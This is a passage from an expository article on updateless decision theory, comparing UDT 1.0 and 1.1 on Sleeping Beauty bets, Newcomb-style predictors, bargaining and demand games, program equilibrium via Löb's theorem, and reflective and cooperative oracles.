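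Dai objected that discarding the histories in which the observation does not occur is "at best useless busywork", and at worst prevents instances with different observations from coordinating. He thought Oesterheld's agent would be close to UDT 1.0 if it kept those histories and had more realistic beliefs about what its act implied about its other acts. Oesterheld agreed that his agent coordinates poorly across observations, but he saw no good evidential remedy. An agent may prefer different policies after different observations, so he thought it needed to judge policies from its perspective before either observation.

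### Conitzer's counterexample

Conitzer had already described a case in which an evidential agent updates on one observation and treats its act there as evidence about its act at another. In his variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she does not remember Monday. One coin determines whether her room on Monday is white or black. A second coin determines whether her room on Tuesday is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

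| Colour coin | Second coin | Monday | Tuesday | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Grey | White | Grey | 1/4 |
| White | Opposite | White | Black | 1/4 |
| Black | Opposite | Black | White | 1/4 |
| Black | Grey | Black | Grey | 1/4 |

Before the experiment, a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin lands on "grey". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her another bet, which costs 24 and pays 33 if that coin landed on "opposite". If she accepts every bet, she loses 2 whichever way the coin lands. After "grey", she gains 22 on the first bet and loses 24 on the only later bet. After "opposite", she loses 20 on the first bet and gains 9 on each of the two later bets.

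Suppose she wakes in a white room. Three of the four cases include exactly one white room, so halfers and thirders should agree that "opposite" has probability 2/3. A causal reasoner values accepting at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and refuses. An evidential reasoner notes that white and black are interchangeable, so if she accepts here, she would surely accept in a black room too. She counts both gains after "opposite" and values accepting at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she accepts in both rooms and falls into the trap.

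Conitzer traces the mistake to a biased selection of cases. In the white room, Beauty has ruled out the case with a black room followed by a grey one, the only case in which accepting in a black room loses money, but she still counts the cases in which accepting there makes a profit.

An updateless agent still counts the case that updating rules out. Accepting in both rooms is worth 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3, so a UDT 1.1 agent rejects that policy. A UDT 1.0 agent also refuses. If it believes its two answers must match, it expects −3 from accepting. If it thinks they are independent, accepting in the white room changes its expected payoff by 1/2 × 9 − 1/4 × 24 = −1.5. The belief that the answers must match lets a UDT 1.0 agent coordinate across observations. The same kind of belief made evidential Beauty lose money, but it does no harm here because the UDT 1.0 agent has not updated.

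In *A Dutch book for CDT thirders*, Korzukhin (2020) argues that causal thirders can also lose money. He constructs a set of losing bets for a generalised version of Sleeping Beauty and concludes that CDT goes wrong by letting outcomes the agent knows to be impossible influence its decision. His argument is compatible with Taylor's theorem, which implies that a causal thirder can follow the best policy but does not guarantee that she will.

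### Predictors that do not run copies

A Newcomb predictor who is right 75% of the time is not running an exact copy of the agent on every occasion. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, studied whether a causal reasoner can still find the best policy acceptable by adopting suitable beliefs about where it is. ("Ex ante" means judged from before the agent enters the problem.)

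They suppose that this predictor uses a coin to decide whether to simulate the agent or fill the closed box at random. A thirder gives probability 1/3 to being the simulation. Taking one box gains $1 million if the agent is the simulation and costs $1,000 if it is not, for an average gain of about $332,667. The agent can expect to make 1.5 choices, and multiplying the average gain by 1.5 gives $499,000. This is exactly the difference between the average payoffs of the two policies, which are $750,000 for taking one box and $251,000 for taking two.

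Another of their examples has a more complicated response. Dorothea has to decide whether to cooperate with her twin, Theodora, who faces the decision twice and forgets the first time. Dorothea gets 3 if everyone always cooperates and 5 if only she defects. If Theodora defects at least once, Dorothea gets 0 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability:

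F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Someone could produce this response by simulating Dorothea three times and copying the majority with probability 5/6, and otherwise doing the opposite. Dorothea's expected utility is 2(1 − *p*) + 3F(p)². If she reasons causally and allows for being one of the simulations, three policies are fixed points:

| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Expected utility |
|---|---|
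| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

As in the driver's variant, the fixed points include both the best policy and the worst.

Cooper and colleagues proved that suitable beliefs exist whenever the response to the agent's policy is differentiable, meaning that a small change in the policy produces a nearly proportional change in the response. The best policy is then among those a causal reasoner can accept. If the response is continuous but not differentiable, simulations can approximate the response, and the best policies for the approximations approach those for the original problem.

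If a small change in policy can make the response jump, no such guarantee is possible. There is a problem with a single best policy that CDT cannot support under any theory of self-locating beliefs that meets two modest requirements. First, if an exact copy of the agent may exist, the agent must give some probability to being that copy and treat its own act as making the copy's matching act more likely. Second, it must give no probability to being in a situation that its policy rules out. Taylor's proof does not apply here because it relies on small changes in policy having small effects.

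### Searching for the best policy

The best policy is also harder to compute than a fixed point. Tewolde and colleagues showed in 2023 that deciding whether any policy reaches a given value is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that works quickly on every large problem. Finding a fixed point, a policy whose acts each look best to a causal reasoner, belongs to an easier class of problems, and a program can search for one by repeatedly making small improvements.

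*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 61 problems, including some in which an agent cannot tell whether it is in a simulated test. Gurobi, a commercial program that searches directly for the best policy, failed on all but tiny examples. Regret matching, a method from game theory, usually found fixed points far faster than the standard gradient method, and its policies were worth at least as much. But a fast search for fixed points can still stop at a poor policy. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) applies a technique for optimising polynomials to games of this kind, including the absent-minded driver.

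A game with several players may have no Nash equilibrium if players forget. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, treated each player as several selves and showed that every finite game has an equilibrium between these selves, which is weaker than a Nash equilibrium. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, compared the difficulty of finding Nash equilibria with that of finding the causal and evidential versions of this weaker equilibrium.

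### Plans and their implementation

Philosophers ask a similar question about plans. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz calls a plan rationally choosable if an agent could rationally settle on it in advance, knowing that it would carry out the plan. A plan is rationally implementable if the agent could rationally do what the plan prescribes at each step. One might expect the same plans to be choosable and implementable for an agent whose basic desires stay the same and who receives no surprising information.

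Schwarz tests this with a problem from Arif Ahmed called Newcomb Insurance. A transparent box is empty, and a closed box contains $100 if a very reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box. After choosing, but before opening the closed box, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right. A bet on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25.

| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
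|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet on "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet on "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet on "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

A CDT agent that makes the choices one at a time will bet on "right", since it trusts the predictor. Knowing it will bet this way, it can take one box. It is then confident that the predictor expected one box, so it compares $125 for taking one box with $25 for taking two. But it could not choose "one box, bet on 'right'" as a single plan, because with the prediction held fixed, taking two boxes and betting on "wrong" pays $175.

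Schwarz does not consider this a flaw in CDT. An agent controls only its present choice, so it should treat its later acts like those of another agent. A better combination of acts is irrelevant if the agent cannot bring it about.

He sharpens the conflict in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* by letting the agent toss a coin to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor can foresee that the agent will toss the coin, but not how it will land. The only plan a CDT agent can settle on is to toss the coin and bet on "wrong", which is worth $75 on average if the closed box is equally likely to be full or empty. If the agent instead chooses one step at a time, it can take one box, bet on "right" and expect $125, which is $50 more than it expects when it can choose a whole plan.

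This result depends on evaluating plans causally, with the prediction held fixed. An updateless agent takes into account that the prediction will match its policy. With a perfect predictor, it values the four plans at $125, $75, $25 and −$25, in the order of the table, and the coin does not improve on $125, so it chooses the first plan. If it expects to take one box, betting on "right" is the better act, and if it expects to bet on "right", taking one box is the better act. Each step of the best plan is therefore also the best act under both UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1.

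The $125 also depends on how a CDT agent chooses between fixed points, which are options that would still look best once chosen. Schwarz favours a version of CDT that picks the best fixed point. In the driver's variant, an agent with SIA probabilities that followed this rule would drive on, because at an exit it would expect 2 from that policy, 1 from always leaving and 0.8 from the mixture. A more permissive version accepts any fixed point. Schwarz shows that under this version, apart from some unusual cases, a choosable plan is always implementable. But an agent that follows it can choose a bad fixed point.

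In a comment on Schwarz's post, Dmitri Gallow described a case in which choosing one step at a time clearly loses money. An agent chooses box A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next box in the cycle. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box it expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next box, and a bill for $100 in the one after that. Suppose the agent is holding A and gives probability *x* to keeping it. Keeping A is worth 100*x* − 100 dollars, and exchanging it is worth 100*x* − 60. The exchange looks $40 better whatever *x* is, so a CDT agent pays $60 and ends up with an empty box. It would make the same mistake whichever box it started with.

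An updateless agent values keeping the box at $0 and exchanging it at −$60, so it keeps the box. Schwarz replied that much depends on whether the predictor can foresee how an undecided agent will choose. If it cannot, he thought keeping the box is right at the second step. If it can, he agreed that CDT requires the exchange and called the case "still worrying".

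## What do the two formulations recommend in bargaining?

Most of the predictors so far had nothing to gain from the agent's choice. In a bargain, the other party has a stake in that choice and can use what it knows about the agent to get what it wants.

### An offer from a predictor

Suppose a proposer and an agent have 10 to divide. The proposer can make a fair offer, which gives each of them 5, or a greedy offer, which gives the proposer 9 and the agent 1. If the agent refuses, both get nothing. The proposer can predict the agent's whole policy, and it makes the offer that gives it the most among those the agent would accept. If the agent would refuse both offers, the proposer makes the greedy one.

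Without the prediction, this would be a simple form of the game in *Ultimatum Game*, where a proposer offers a split of $10 and a responder either accepts it or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. That game models bargains in which neither side can go elsewhere, as when a town has only one person selling a used car and only one person looking to buy one.

| If the offer is fair | If the offer is greedy | The proposer offers | Agent gets | Proposer gets |
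|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | Greedy | 1 | 9 |
| Accept | Refuse | Fair | 5 | 5 |
| Refuse | Accept | Greedy | 1 | 9 |
| Refuse | Refuse | Greedy | 0 | 0 |

An agent that updates will accept a greedy offer, because it gets 1 by accepting and 0 by refusing. The proposer foresees this and never offers it more. A UDT 1.1 agent compares the four policies and decides to accept only fair offers, so it gets 5 and never has to carry out its threat to refuse.

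A UDT 1.0 agent considering a greedy offer values accepting it at 1 and refusing it at 5*q*, where *q* is the probability it assigns to accepting a fair offer. It therefore refuses if *q* is above 1/5, as it surely is for most agents. But the policy of refusing fair offers and accepting greedy ones is a fixed point. If the agent changed only its answer to a fair offer, the proposer would still make the greedy one, and the agent would still get 1. If it changed only its answer to a greedy offer, it would refuse everything and get 0, so it has to change both answers to get 5.

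This trap is weaker than the one with the red and green buttons because it depends partly on a tie. An agent that is certain to accept greedy offers expects never to see a fair one, so how it would answer a fair offer doesn't affect its expected payoff. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the proposer makes the fair offer whatever it predicts. The four policies, in the order of the table, then have expected payoffs of 1.04, 5, 0.99 and 0, and only the best one is still a fixed point. The perverse agent gains 0.05 by accepting fair offers, and once it does, it can raise its payoff from 1.04 to 5 by refusing greedy ones.

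The chance of an unconditional fair offer can be arbitrarily small, but not zero. Game theorists use a similar device, the "trembling hand", to discard equilibria that depend on careless plans for situations that never arise. This device would not help with the buttons, because both tries are certain to happen.

If some proposers make greedy offers to everyone without predicting the response, an agent that refuses those offers gets nothing from them. Let *d* be the prior probability of meeting such a proposer. Accepting only fair offers is worth 5(1 − *d*) on average and accepting everything is worth 1, so the agent should refuse greedy offers if *d* is below 0.8. It can do better by refusing them with a probability slightly above 4/9. A proposer who predicts this expects slightly less than 5 from a greedy offer and so makes the fair one, while the agent collects about 5/9 on average from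 proposers who don't predict. This policy beats accepting everything if *d* is below about 0.9.

### The demand game

The proposer follows a fixed rule, so the agent can work out how the proposer will respond to each policy. This is harder when the other party is also choosing a policy. In a game Slepnev described in 2011, two players each write down an integer from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number it wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. Players who write 4 and 3 receive those amounts and leave 3 unclaimed.

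Every split of 10 is a Nash equilibrium. If one player writes 7 and the other 3, either would lose by asking for less and get nothing by asking for more. A split of 10 and 0 is also an equilibrium, because the player who writes 10 already gets everything and the other gets nothing whatever it writes. If both write 10, both get nothing, but this is an equilibrium too, because neither can gain while the other claims everything. No other pair is an equilibrium. If the total is below 10, either player can gain by asking for more, and if it is above 10, at least one can gain by asking for less.

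UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 give the same recommendation when two players have no information about each other's numbers. Each player has only one possible observation, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing a number. Against an exact copy in the same situation, both formulations recommend 5, because the copy will write the same number and 5 is the most that both can get. Against a stranger, the recommendation depends on the agent's prior. An agent that considers every number from 0 to 10 equally likely expects *n*(11 − *n*)/11 from writing *n*. This is highest, at about 2.73, when *n* is 5 or 6. If two such agents both break the tie by writing 6, they get nothing.

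Dai proposed UDT 1.1 as a straightforward fix for cases where every agent has the same source code and the same preferences. When one of these agents supposes that it follows a certain policy, the shared code also fixes what the others do, and because their preferences are the same, they all rank the policies alike. The players in Slepnev's two games with shared payoffs at least agreed on which outcome was best. In the demand game, one player ranks 7 and 3 above 3 and 7, and the other ranks them the opposite way, so they have no shared best pair to compute.

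Two players can each follow UDT 1.1 correctly and still reach an outcome that is bad for both. If each thinks the other will adapt to whatever policy it faces, the best policy for each is to demand 9, so both do. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a similar case in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out. The agenda proposes a "safe Pareto improvement", a change to how the parties negotiate that leaves all of them better off however they would otherwise have bargained. For example, they might agree in advance to a less destructive outcome if their demands clash. Such an agreement limits the damage but doesn't settle who should get the larger share.

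Logical correlation had not been enough even for the two numbered copies in Dai's example, so he suggested approaching bargaining from the top down, by specifying a fair way to merge the agents' preferences while also working out how to get them to join.

### Cooperation without shared code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that share code can cooperate even though their preferences differ. In the version that Soares and Fallenstein use, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player is better off defecting whatever the other does, so a CDT agent defects even against an exact copy. An updateless agent reasons that the copy will make the same choice it does, so it will get 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. It therefore cooperates, even though it cares only about its own payoff.

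The opponent need not be an exact copy. Soares and Fallenstein think it also seems prudent to cooperate with an opponent who is guaranteed to match the agent's act 90% of the time. Cooperating is then worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. With these payoffs, cooperating is better if the acts match more than 75% of the time.

Suppose the two copies have numbers, as in Dai's coordination problem. An agent that cares equally about both copies values "both cooperate" at an average of 2 per copy and "copy 1 defects, copy 2 cooperates" at 1.5, so UDT 1.1 has both cooperate. But if each copy cares only about itself once it knows its number, copy 1 values the second policy at 3 and copy 2 values it at 0. They still share their code, but they disagree about which policy is best, so the instruction to find the best policy and do one's part would lead them to different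 policies.

Agents with different code must also establish that their acts are linked. One early solution was a program that cooperates only if its opponent's source code is identical to its own. If two people wrote such a program in different programming languages, their programs would defect against each other. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, describes a more flexible program called FairBot. It reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it can prove, in ordinary arithmetic, that the opponent will cooperate with it.

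When two FairBots meet, each looks for a proof that the other cooperates, and Löb's theorem implies that both will cooperate. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If S had a proof, each FairBot would find that the other cooperates and would cooperate in return, so S would be true. Arithmetic can prove this conditional, so it can also prove S. The argument does not depend on how the programs are written. An opponent cannot exploit FairBot by defecting, because no sound system proves that a defector cooperates.

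FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, earning 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. To fix this, LaVictoire and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the program that always cooperates.

These programs succeed because the Prisoner's Dilemma has an obvious outcome to look for, but the demand game has eleven possible splits. Suppose one program writes 5 if it can prove that the other writes 5, and another writes 6 if it can prove that the other writes 4. Each writes 10 if it finds no proof. Neither proof exists, so both write 10 and get nothing. In the discussion of *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, Slepnev recalled that when others were excited about this line of work, he had predicted it would lead to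 "a zoo of solutions" instead of one best solution, and he thought he had been right. Demski also gave that outcome a significant probability, though he had recently become more optimistic.

### A predictor that gets the worse deal

Being able to predict the other player can be a disadvantage. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Soares and Fallenstein's version of the demand game, in which a human plays against an agent that follows UDT and can simulate the human completely. The human can't simulate the agent but knows that it can predict the human's choice, so the human writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, the best reply to 9. Two agents of equal ability would presumably get 5 each.

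This is sometimes called the stupid winner paradox, though some people find nothing paradoxical in it. If the weaker player were a rock with "9" painted on it, its opponent could also expect no more than 1, and that wouldn't make the rock good at bargaining. But the rock's number would be 9 against any opponent, while the human chooses 9 because they believe the agent will find out the number and then make the best of it. If the agent were known to hold out for half, the same human would write 5.

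A policy for the agent specifies a reply to each number the human might write. The agent could always take what is left, or it could hold out, taking what is left only if the human asks for 5 or less and otherwise writing 10 so that both get nothing. Let *h* be the probability that the human would recognise the policy of holding out and respond by writing 5, and suppose that the human otherwise writes 9. Holding out is then worth 5*h* and always taking what is left is worth 1, so holding out is better if *h* is above 1/5. Choosing a policy can therefore help the agent, provided that the human's number depends on that policy.

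A UDT agent does not update on its observations, but here it learns the human's number by calculation, and neither formulation requires it to ignore what it can prove. If the agent has finished the simulation before it starts comparing policies, it is already certain that the human writes 9. Every policy that answers 9 with 1 is then worth 1, and every other policy is worth nothing, so UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 agents both settle for 1. To do better, the agent would have to either choose its policy before completing the simulation, and risk choosing before it has thought enough, or keep reasoning from an earlier state in which it did not know a mathematical fact that it now knows.

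### Paperclips, staples and a digit of pi

Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* asks whether an agent should reason from such an earlier state. The agent wants only to maximise paperclips. Omega tells it that the millionth digit of pi is odd, and that Omega has therefore given it control of a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. Had the digit been even, Omega would have given an agent that wants only staples control of a universe that could produce more paperclips than staples.

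| Millionth digit of pi | Who has control | If used for paperclips | If used for staples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | Paperclip maximiser | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ |
| Even | Staples maximiser | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁰ |

The paperclip maximiser checks the calculation, and the digit is odd. A staples maximiser then asks it to hand over control. The staples maximiser argues that before either of them knew the digit, they would both have wanted a deal in which whoever got control gave it to the other. That deal would have given the paperclip maximiser a 1/2 probability of 10²⁰ paperclips instead of a 1/2 probability of 10¹⁰.

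The two formulations of UDT give the same answer here, because the paperclip maximiser has only one situation in which to act. Its choice depends on its prior. If the prior gives each parity a probability of 1/2, the expected loss from handing over control is half of 10¹⁰ paperclips. The expected gain is half of 10²⁰ paperclips multiplied by the amount by which handing over control raises the probability that the staples maximiser would have done the same. So the agent should hand over control if its choice raises that probability by more than one in ten billion. If the prior already includes the digit, the even case has no weight, and handing over control loses 10¹⁰ paperclips with no expected gain.

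Dai saw that accepting the staples maximiser's argument would commit agents to a general principle that they should act as if they had made the deals they would have made without knowing some of the logical facts they know. He didn't know how far to take this principle. One can imagine an agent that hasn't yet worked out even simple logical facts, such as that the first digit of pi is odd.

The replies to *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* show that either position is hard to hold. One commenter argued that the agent should "take the whole pie", because agents that coordinate may use any knowledge they share, and both maximisers can calculate the digit. Once both know the digit, the staples maximiser has nothing to offer. A coin toss would be different, because the agents in the heads and tails cases would see different results.

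Another participant asked what the agent would do if Omega explained the arrangement before the agent could calculate the digit, and offered to replace the agent with one that would later hand over control. Accepting seems right, since it exchanges a 1/2 probability of 10¹⁰ paperclips for a 1/2 probability of 10²⁰. If so, an agent that takes the whole pie would earlier have wanted to be a different kind of agent, which is the same objection that proponents of updateless decision theory raise against updating.

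The first commenter then analysed the problem as a Prisoner's Dilemma between a winner, who has control, and a loser, who doesn't. For a player who does not yet know which it will be, the expected numbers of paperclips (or of staples, for the other player) are as follows:

| | Other would hand over control | Other would keep control |
|---|---|---|
| **Hand over control** | ½ × 10²⁰ | 0 |
| **Keep control** | ½ × 10²⁰ + ½ × 10¹⁰ | ½ × 10¹⁰ |

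Two players who don't know the digit can both gain by agreeing to hand over control. A winner who knows the digit can only choose between 10¹⁰ and nothing, and the loser has no leverage. Knowing the digit therefore makes both players worse off in expectation, whatever it turns out to be. The commenter briefly decided that this was acceptable, since learning the fact just makes the winner stronger, but then changed their mind and admitted to being confused. One idea was to include a second pair of players for whom the digit is even, although such players cannot exist. All four would set aside what they did not have in common, choose together, and then apply their own information. This treats a mathematical fact the way UDT 1.1 treats an observation.

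A longer argument for paying uses counterfactual mugging with the digit in place of the coin. Its premises are that an agent should do what it would have committed to do, and that making a commitment is like writing a successor program. Suppose an AI that doesn't know the digit writes a program that will face Omega and can calculate the digit. The AI has to supply only one bit, which tells the program whether to pay if asked. Telling it to pay amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd. An AI that gives each parity a probability of 1/2 should take the bet, so its successor should pay even if it has proved that the digit is odd.

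One objection is that the successor should act on the digit once it knows it. But Omega asks for money only if the digit is odd, so being asked already reveals the digit, and the instruction can't be made to depend on it any further. The objector granted this and still thought the instruction should be to refuse. The argument's proponent conceded that it might show only that representing uncertainty about mathematics with probabilities is strange.

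Someone who refuses to pay might be persuaded by the argument that about half of all such digits are odd, so an agent facing many Omegas does better by always paying. The defender of taking the whole pie replied that this changes the problem, because the agent would then be coordinating with players in other thought experiments. The reply fits the problem as Dai stated it, but the result then depends on isolating a single bargain, which few real bargainers can do. Participants also suggested more familiar versions, such as two people negotiating over the goals of an AI they are building together, or a person with conflicting desires who might do better not to merge them until they know more.

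The follow-up post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* develops the argument for paying, but describes itself as speculative and probably confused. A variant of the problem came up at a workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* recounts a series of attempts to solve it, most by the writer and Paul Christiano, ending with one that "seems to work". Even with a satisfactory prior over mathematical facts, the agent would still need a belief about whether the staples maximiser would reciprocate.

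### Choosing an equilibrium by oracle

Two agents that try to predict each other can also get stuck before they reach any question of fairness, because if each simulates the other, neither simulation ever finishes. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid this with an oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult about one another. A program gives the oracle another program *M* and a probability *p*. The oracle answers 1 if the probability that *M* returns 1 is higher than *p*, and 0 if it is lower. If the two are equal, it may answer at random. *M* may itself consult the same oracle.

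The random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will return 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then returns the opposite of the answer. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers 1 or 0 with equal probability, the program returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle may answer randomly. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

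An agent with two acts, 0 and 1, can use the oracle to find the better one. With utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it writes a program that returns 1 with probability:

[E(utility of act 1) − E(utility of act 0) + 1] / 2

This value is above 1/2 exactly when act 1 is better, so the agent asks the oracle whether it is above 1/2 and acts on the answer. The agent doesn't need a list of the other players because it treats them as part of its environment. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of the game, some reflective oracle leads them to play it.

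In the example of the two housemates with the spare key, the oracle can send both to the porch or both to the shed, and its answers are true either way. In a third case, each chooses the porch with probability 1/4, which makes the other indifferent between the two places and lets the oracle answer at random. The three cases are worth 3, 1 and 0.75, respectively. The agents reason perfectly in all three, but they reason causally, each taking the other's behaviour as given. They can therefore end up in a poor equilibrium, as a UDT 1.0 agent can.

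*Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant 2017, joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon) proposes choosing among the reflective oracles. Roughly, a cooperative oracle is a reflective oracle whose outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other available outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. With a cooperative oracle, the housemates go to the porch.

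Garrabrant's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player cooperates with the same probability as the other. Any shared probability *p* from 0 to 1 is a fixed point. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, each player's expected payoff is 2*p*² + 3*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)², which simplifies to 1 + *p*. The cooperative oracle selects *p* = 1, so both players cooperate.

The oracle serves every possible program, and for any program with a utility function, another has the opposite utility function. Any change that helps one program hurts another, so every outcome would be Pareto optimal if the definition counted all programs. Garrabrant therefore counts only the programs on which the outcome depends. If a third party would like the two prisoners to defect, but neither prisoner consults the oracle about it, its preferences don't affect the choice. Garrabrant called this test of dependence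 "clunky" and thought a better one would be hard to find.

A cooperative oracle can choose only among fixed points that the players' programs create. If each prisoner chooses the better act given what the other does, mutual defection is the only fixed point, so the oracle has to report it. A small change to the matching strategy has the same effect. If one player matches the other's probability of cooperating, and the other sets its probability one percentage point lower than the first player's, with a minimum of zero, the only fixed point is for both to defect.

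In the demand game, a cooperative oracle rules out the equilibrium in which both players write 10, but it can't choose between the eleven splits because all of them, including 10 and 0, are Pareto optimal. Garrabrant saw an advantage in letting each player specify what it considers fair and leaving the rest to the oracle, but *Cooperative Oracles* described the question of how a player should do that as "still wide open".

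The plan was to formalise Yudkowsky's idea of how agents can cooperate despite different ideas of fairness without letting others exploit them. Refusing greedy offers with some probability is a way to do this. Suppose a responder thinks that $100 should be split evenly, and refuses an offer of *x* dollars below 50 with probability (50 − *x*)/(100 − *x*). The proposer then expects exactly $50 however little it offers, so it gains nothing from greed. If a proposer sincerely thinks that 60 to 40 is fair and offers $40, the responder refuses one time in six. The proposer still averages $50 and the responder about $33, whereas both would get nothing if the responder always refused.

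Slepnev was excited about reflective oracles at first but lost his enthusiasm. He argued that an oracle can get the players something better than mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma only if it has a "will of its own" that pulls them towards Pareto-optimal outcomes. He came to see such an oracle as another solution imposed on game theory from above. He doubted that anyone would ever reduce game theory to decision theory, and preferred to identify the problems that decision theory can handle. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not one of them, because the players value the same outcome differently.

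The objection is right that the rule for selecting the oracle comes from whoever defines the oracle, not from any player's reasoning. But the rule is less intrusive than Slepnev's phrase suggests, since the oracle always answers truthfully and every player still does what its own program says. Demski pointed out in his reply that the rule also resembles UDT 1.1's choice among fixed points for a single agent. Agents that maximise expected utility in the ordinary way, using probabilities from a cooperative oracle, would still be limited to Nash equilibria, but they would reach roughly the Pareto-optimal ones. That would reproduce UDT 1.1's choice of equilibrium where players share a utility function and extend it to some games where they don't.

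Researchers have developed the idea only a little further. *Distributed Cooperation* sets out a procedure for finding a Pareto-optimal equilibrium of the kind a cooperative oracle would select. It extends an idea already circulating at MIRI from two players with two moves each to any number of players and moves. Garrabrant stopped his series of posts because a co-author planned to turn it into a formal paper. When someone asked years later whether the paper existed, he said he did not intend to return to the subject.

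## What does it cost to choose a whole policy, and is there a middle course?

An agent facing the red and green buttons or Dai's numbered copies has only four policies to compare. The number of policies grows very fast when an agent acts several times and learns something between acts.

### Counting policies

Suppose an agent chooses between two acts at each of five steps. After each act it sees a green or red light, and it remembers every light so far. It has one decision point at the first step, two at the second (one for each colour it might have seen), then four, eight and 16, which makes 31 in all. A policy assigns an act to every decision point, so there are 2³¹ policies, or about 2.1 billion.

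| Steps | Decision points | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 31 | About 2.1 billion |
| 6 | 63 | About 9.2 × 10¹⁸ |

A computer that could evaluate a billion policies a second would need about two seconds for five steps and 292 years for six.

If the agent already has a policy and only wants to know whether changing one act would improve it, there are just 31 changes to check at five steps and 63 at six. UDT 1.0 also chooses act by act, but this doesn't automatically save it work, because it values an act by averaging over all the policies that contain the act. In the five-step problem, each act belongs to 2³⁰ policies. The agent saves work only if it can estimate the average directly, as someone may know that keeping secrets is generally a good idea without having listed the occasions when it is.

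Diffractor's *UDT1.01* (2024), a series of posts about making UDT practical, gives a general formula for the number of policies. With *a* acts, *k* possible signals at each step and *n* steps, there are about kⁿ decision points and therefore about a^(kⁿ) policies. Comparing them all takes about a^(kⁿ) times as long as evaluating one, so the time grows double exponentially with the number of steps.

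In some environments, even a cleverer search can't avoid this work. For any policy, someone could design an environment in which the agent does well if it would follow that policy at every decision point, even those it never reaches, and badly otherwise. A predictor that knew the agent's whole policy could arrange this. An agent that tried policies one at a time would learn from each failure only that it had tried the wrong one. Without other clues, it would have to try about half of the 2.1 billion policies on average.

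Merely describing such environments takes a great deal of information. Specifying an arbitrary one with five steps requires the probability of a red light at each of the 31 decision points under each of the 2³¹ policies, which is about 67 billion numbers. UDT 1.1 assumes that the agent's prior already contains them. Diffractor thinks the name "updateless" is somewhat misleading, since the agent depends on an enormous amount of data about its environment and the theory doesn't explain where the data came from.

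Learning theory has a similar difficulty. A learner that considers every possible rule for sorting strings of bits into two kinds needs to see nearly every string, because the strings it has seen imply nothing about the rest. Learners succeed in practice because the rules they meet come from a much smaller class. Diffractor concludes that progress on UDT also requires restricting the environments, and expects any prior with useful guarantees to favour a restricted class of them.

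### Beliefs from before any thinking

McAllister's version of UDT 1.1 evaluates every policy before it uses its input. An agent with enough computing power to do this could still choose a bad policy, because its beliefs are at their worst before it has done any thinking.

A prior of 1/2 is good for a fair coin, but an agent improves its beliefs about mathematics by calculating. Scott Garrabrant and others proposed a method called logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it calculates. If it has no quick way to work out a distant digit of pi, in the long run it gives a probability of about 10% that the digit is 7. But Demski and colleagues point out that its early probabilities can be almost anything.

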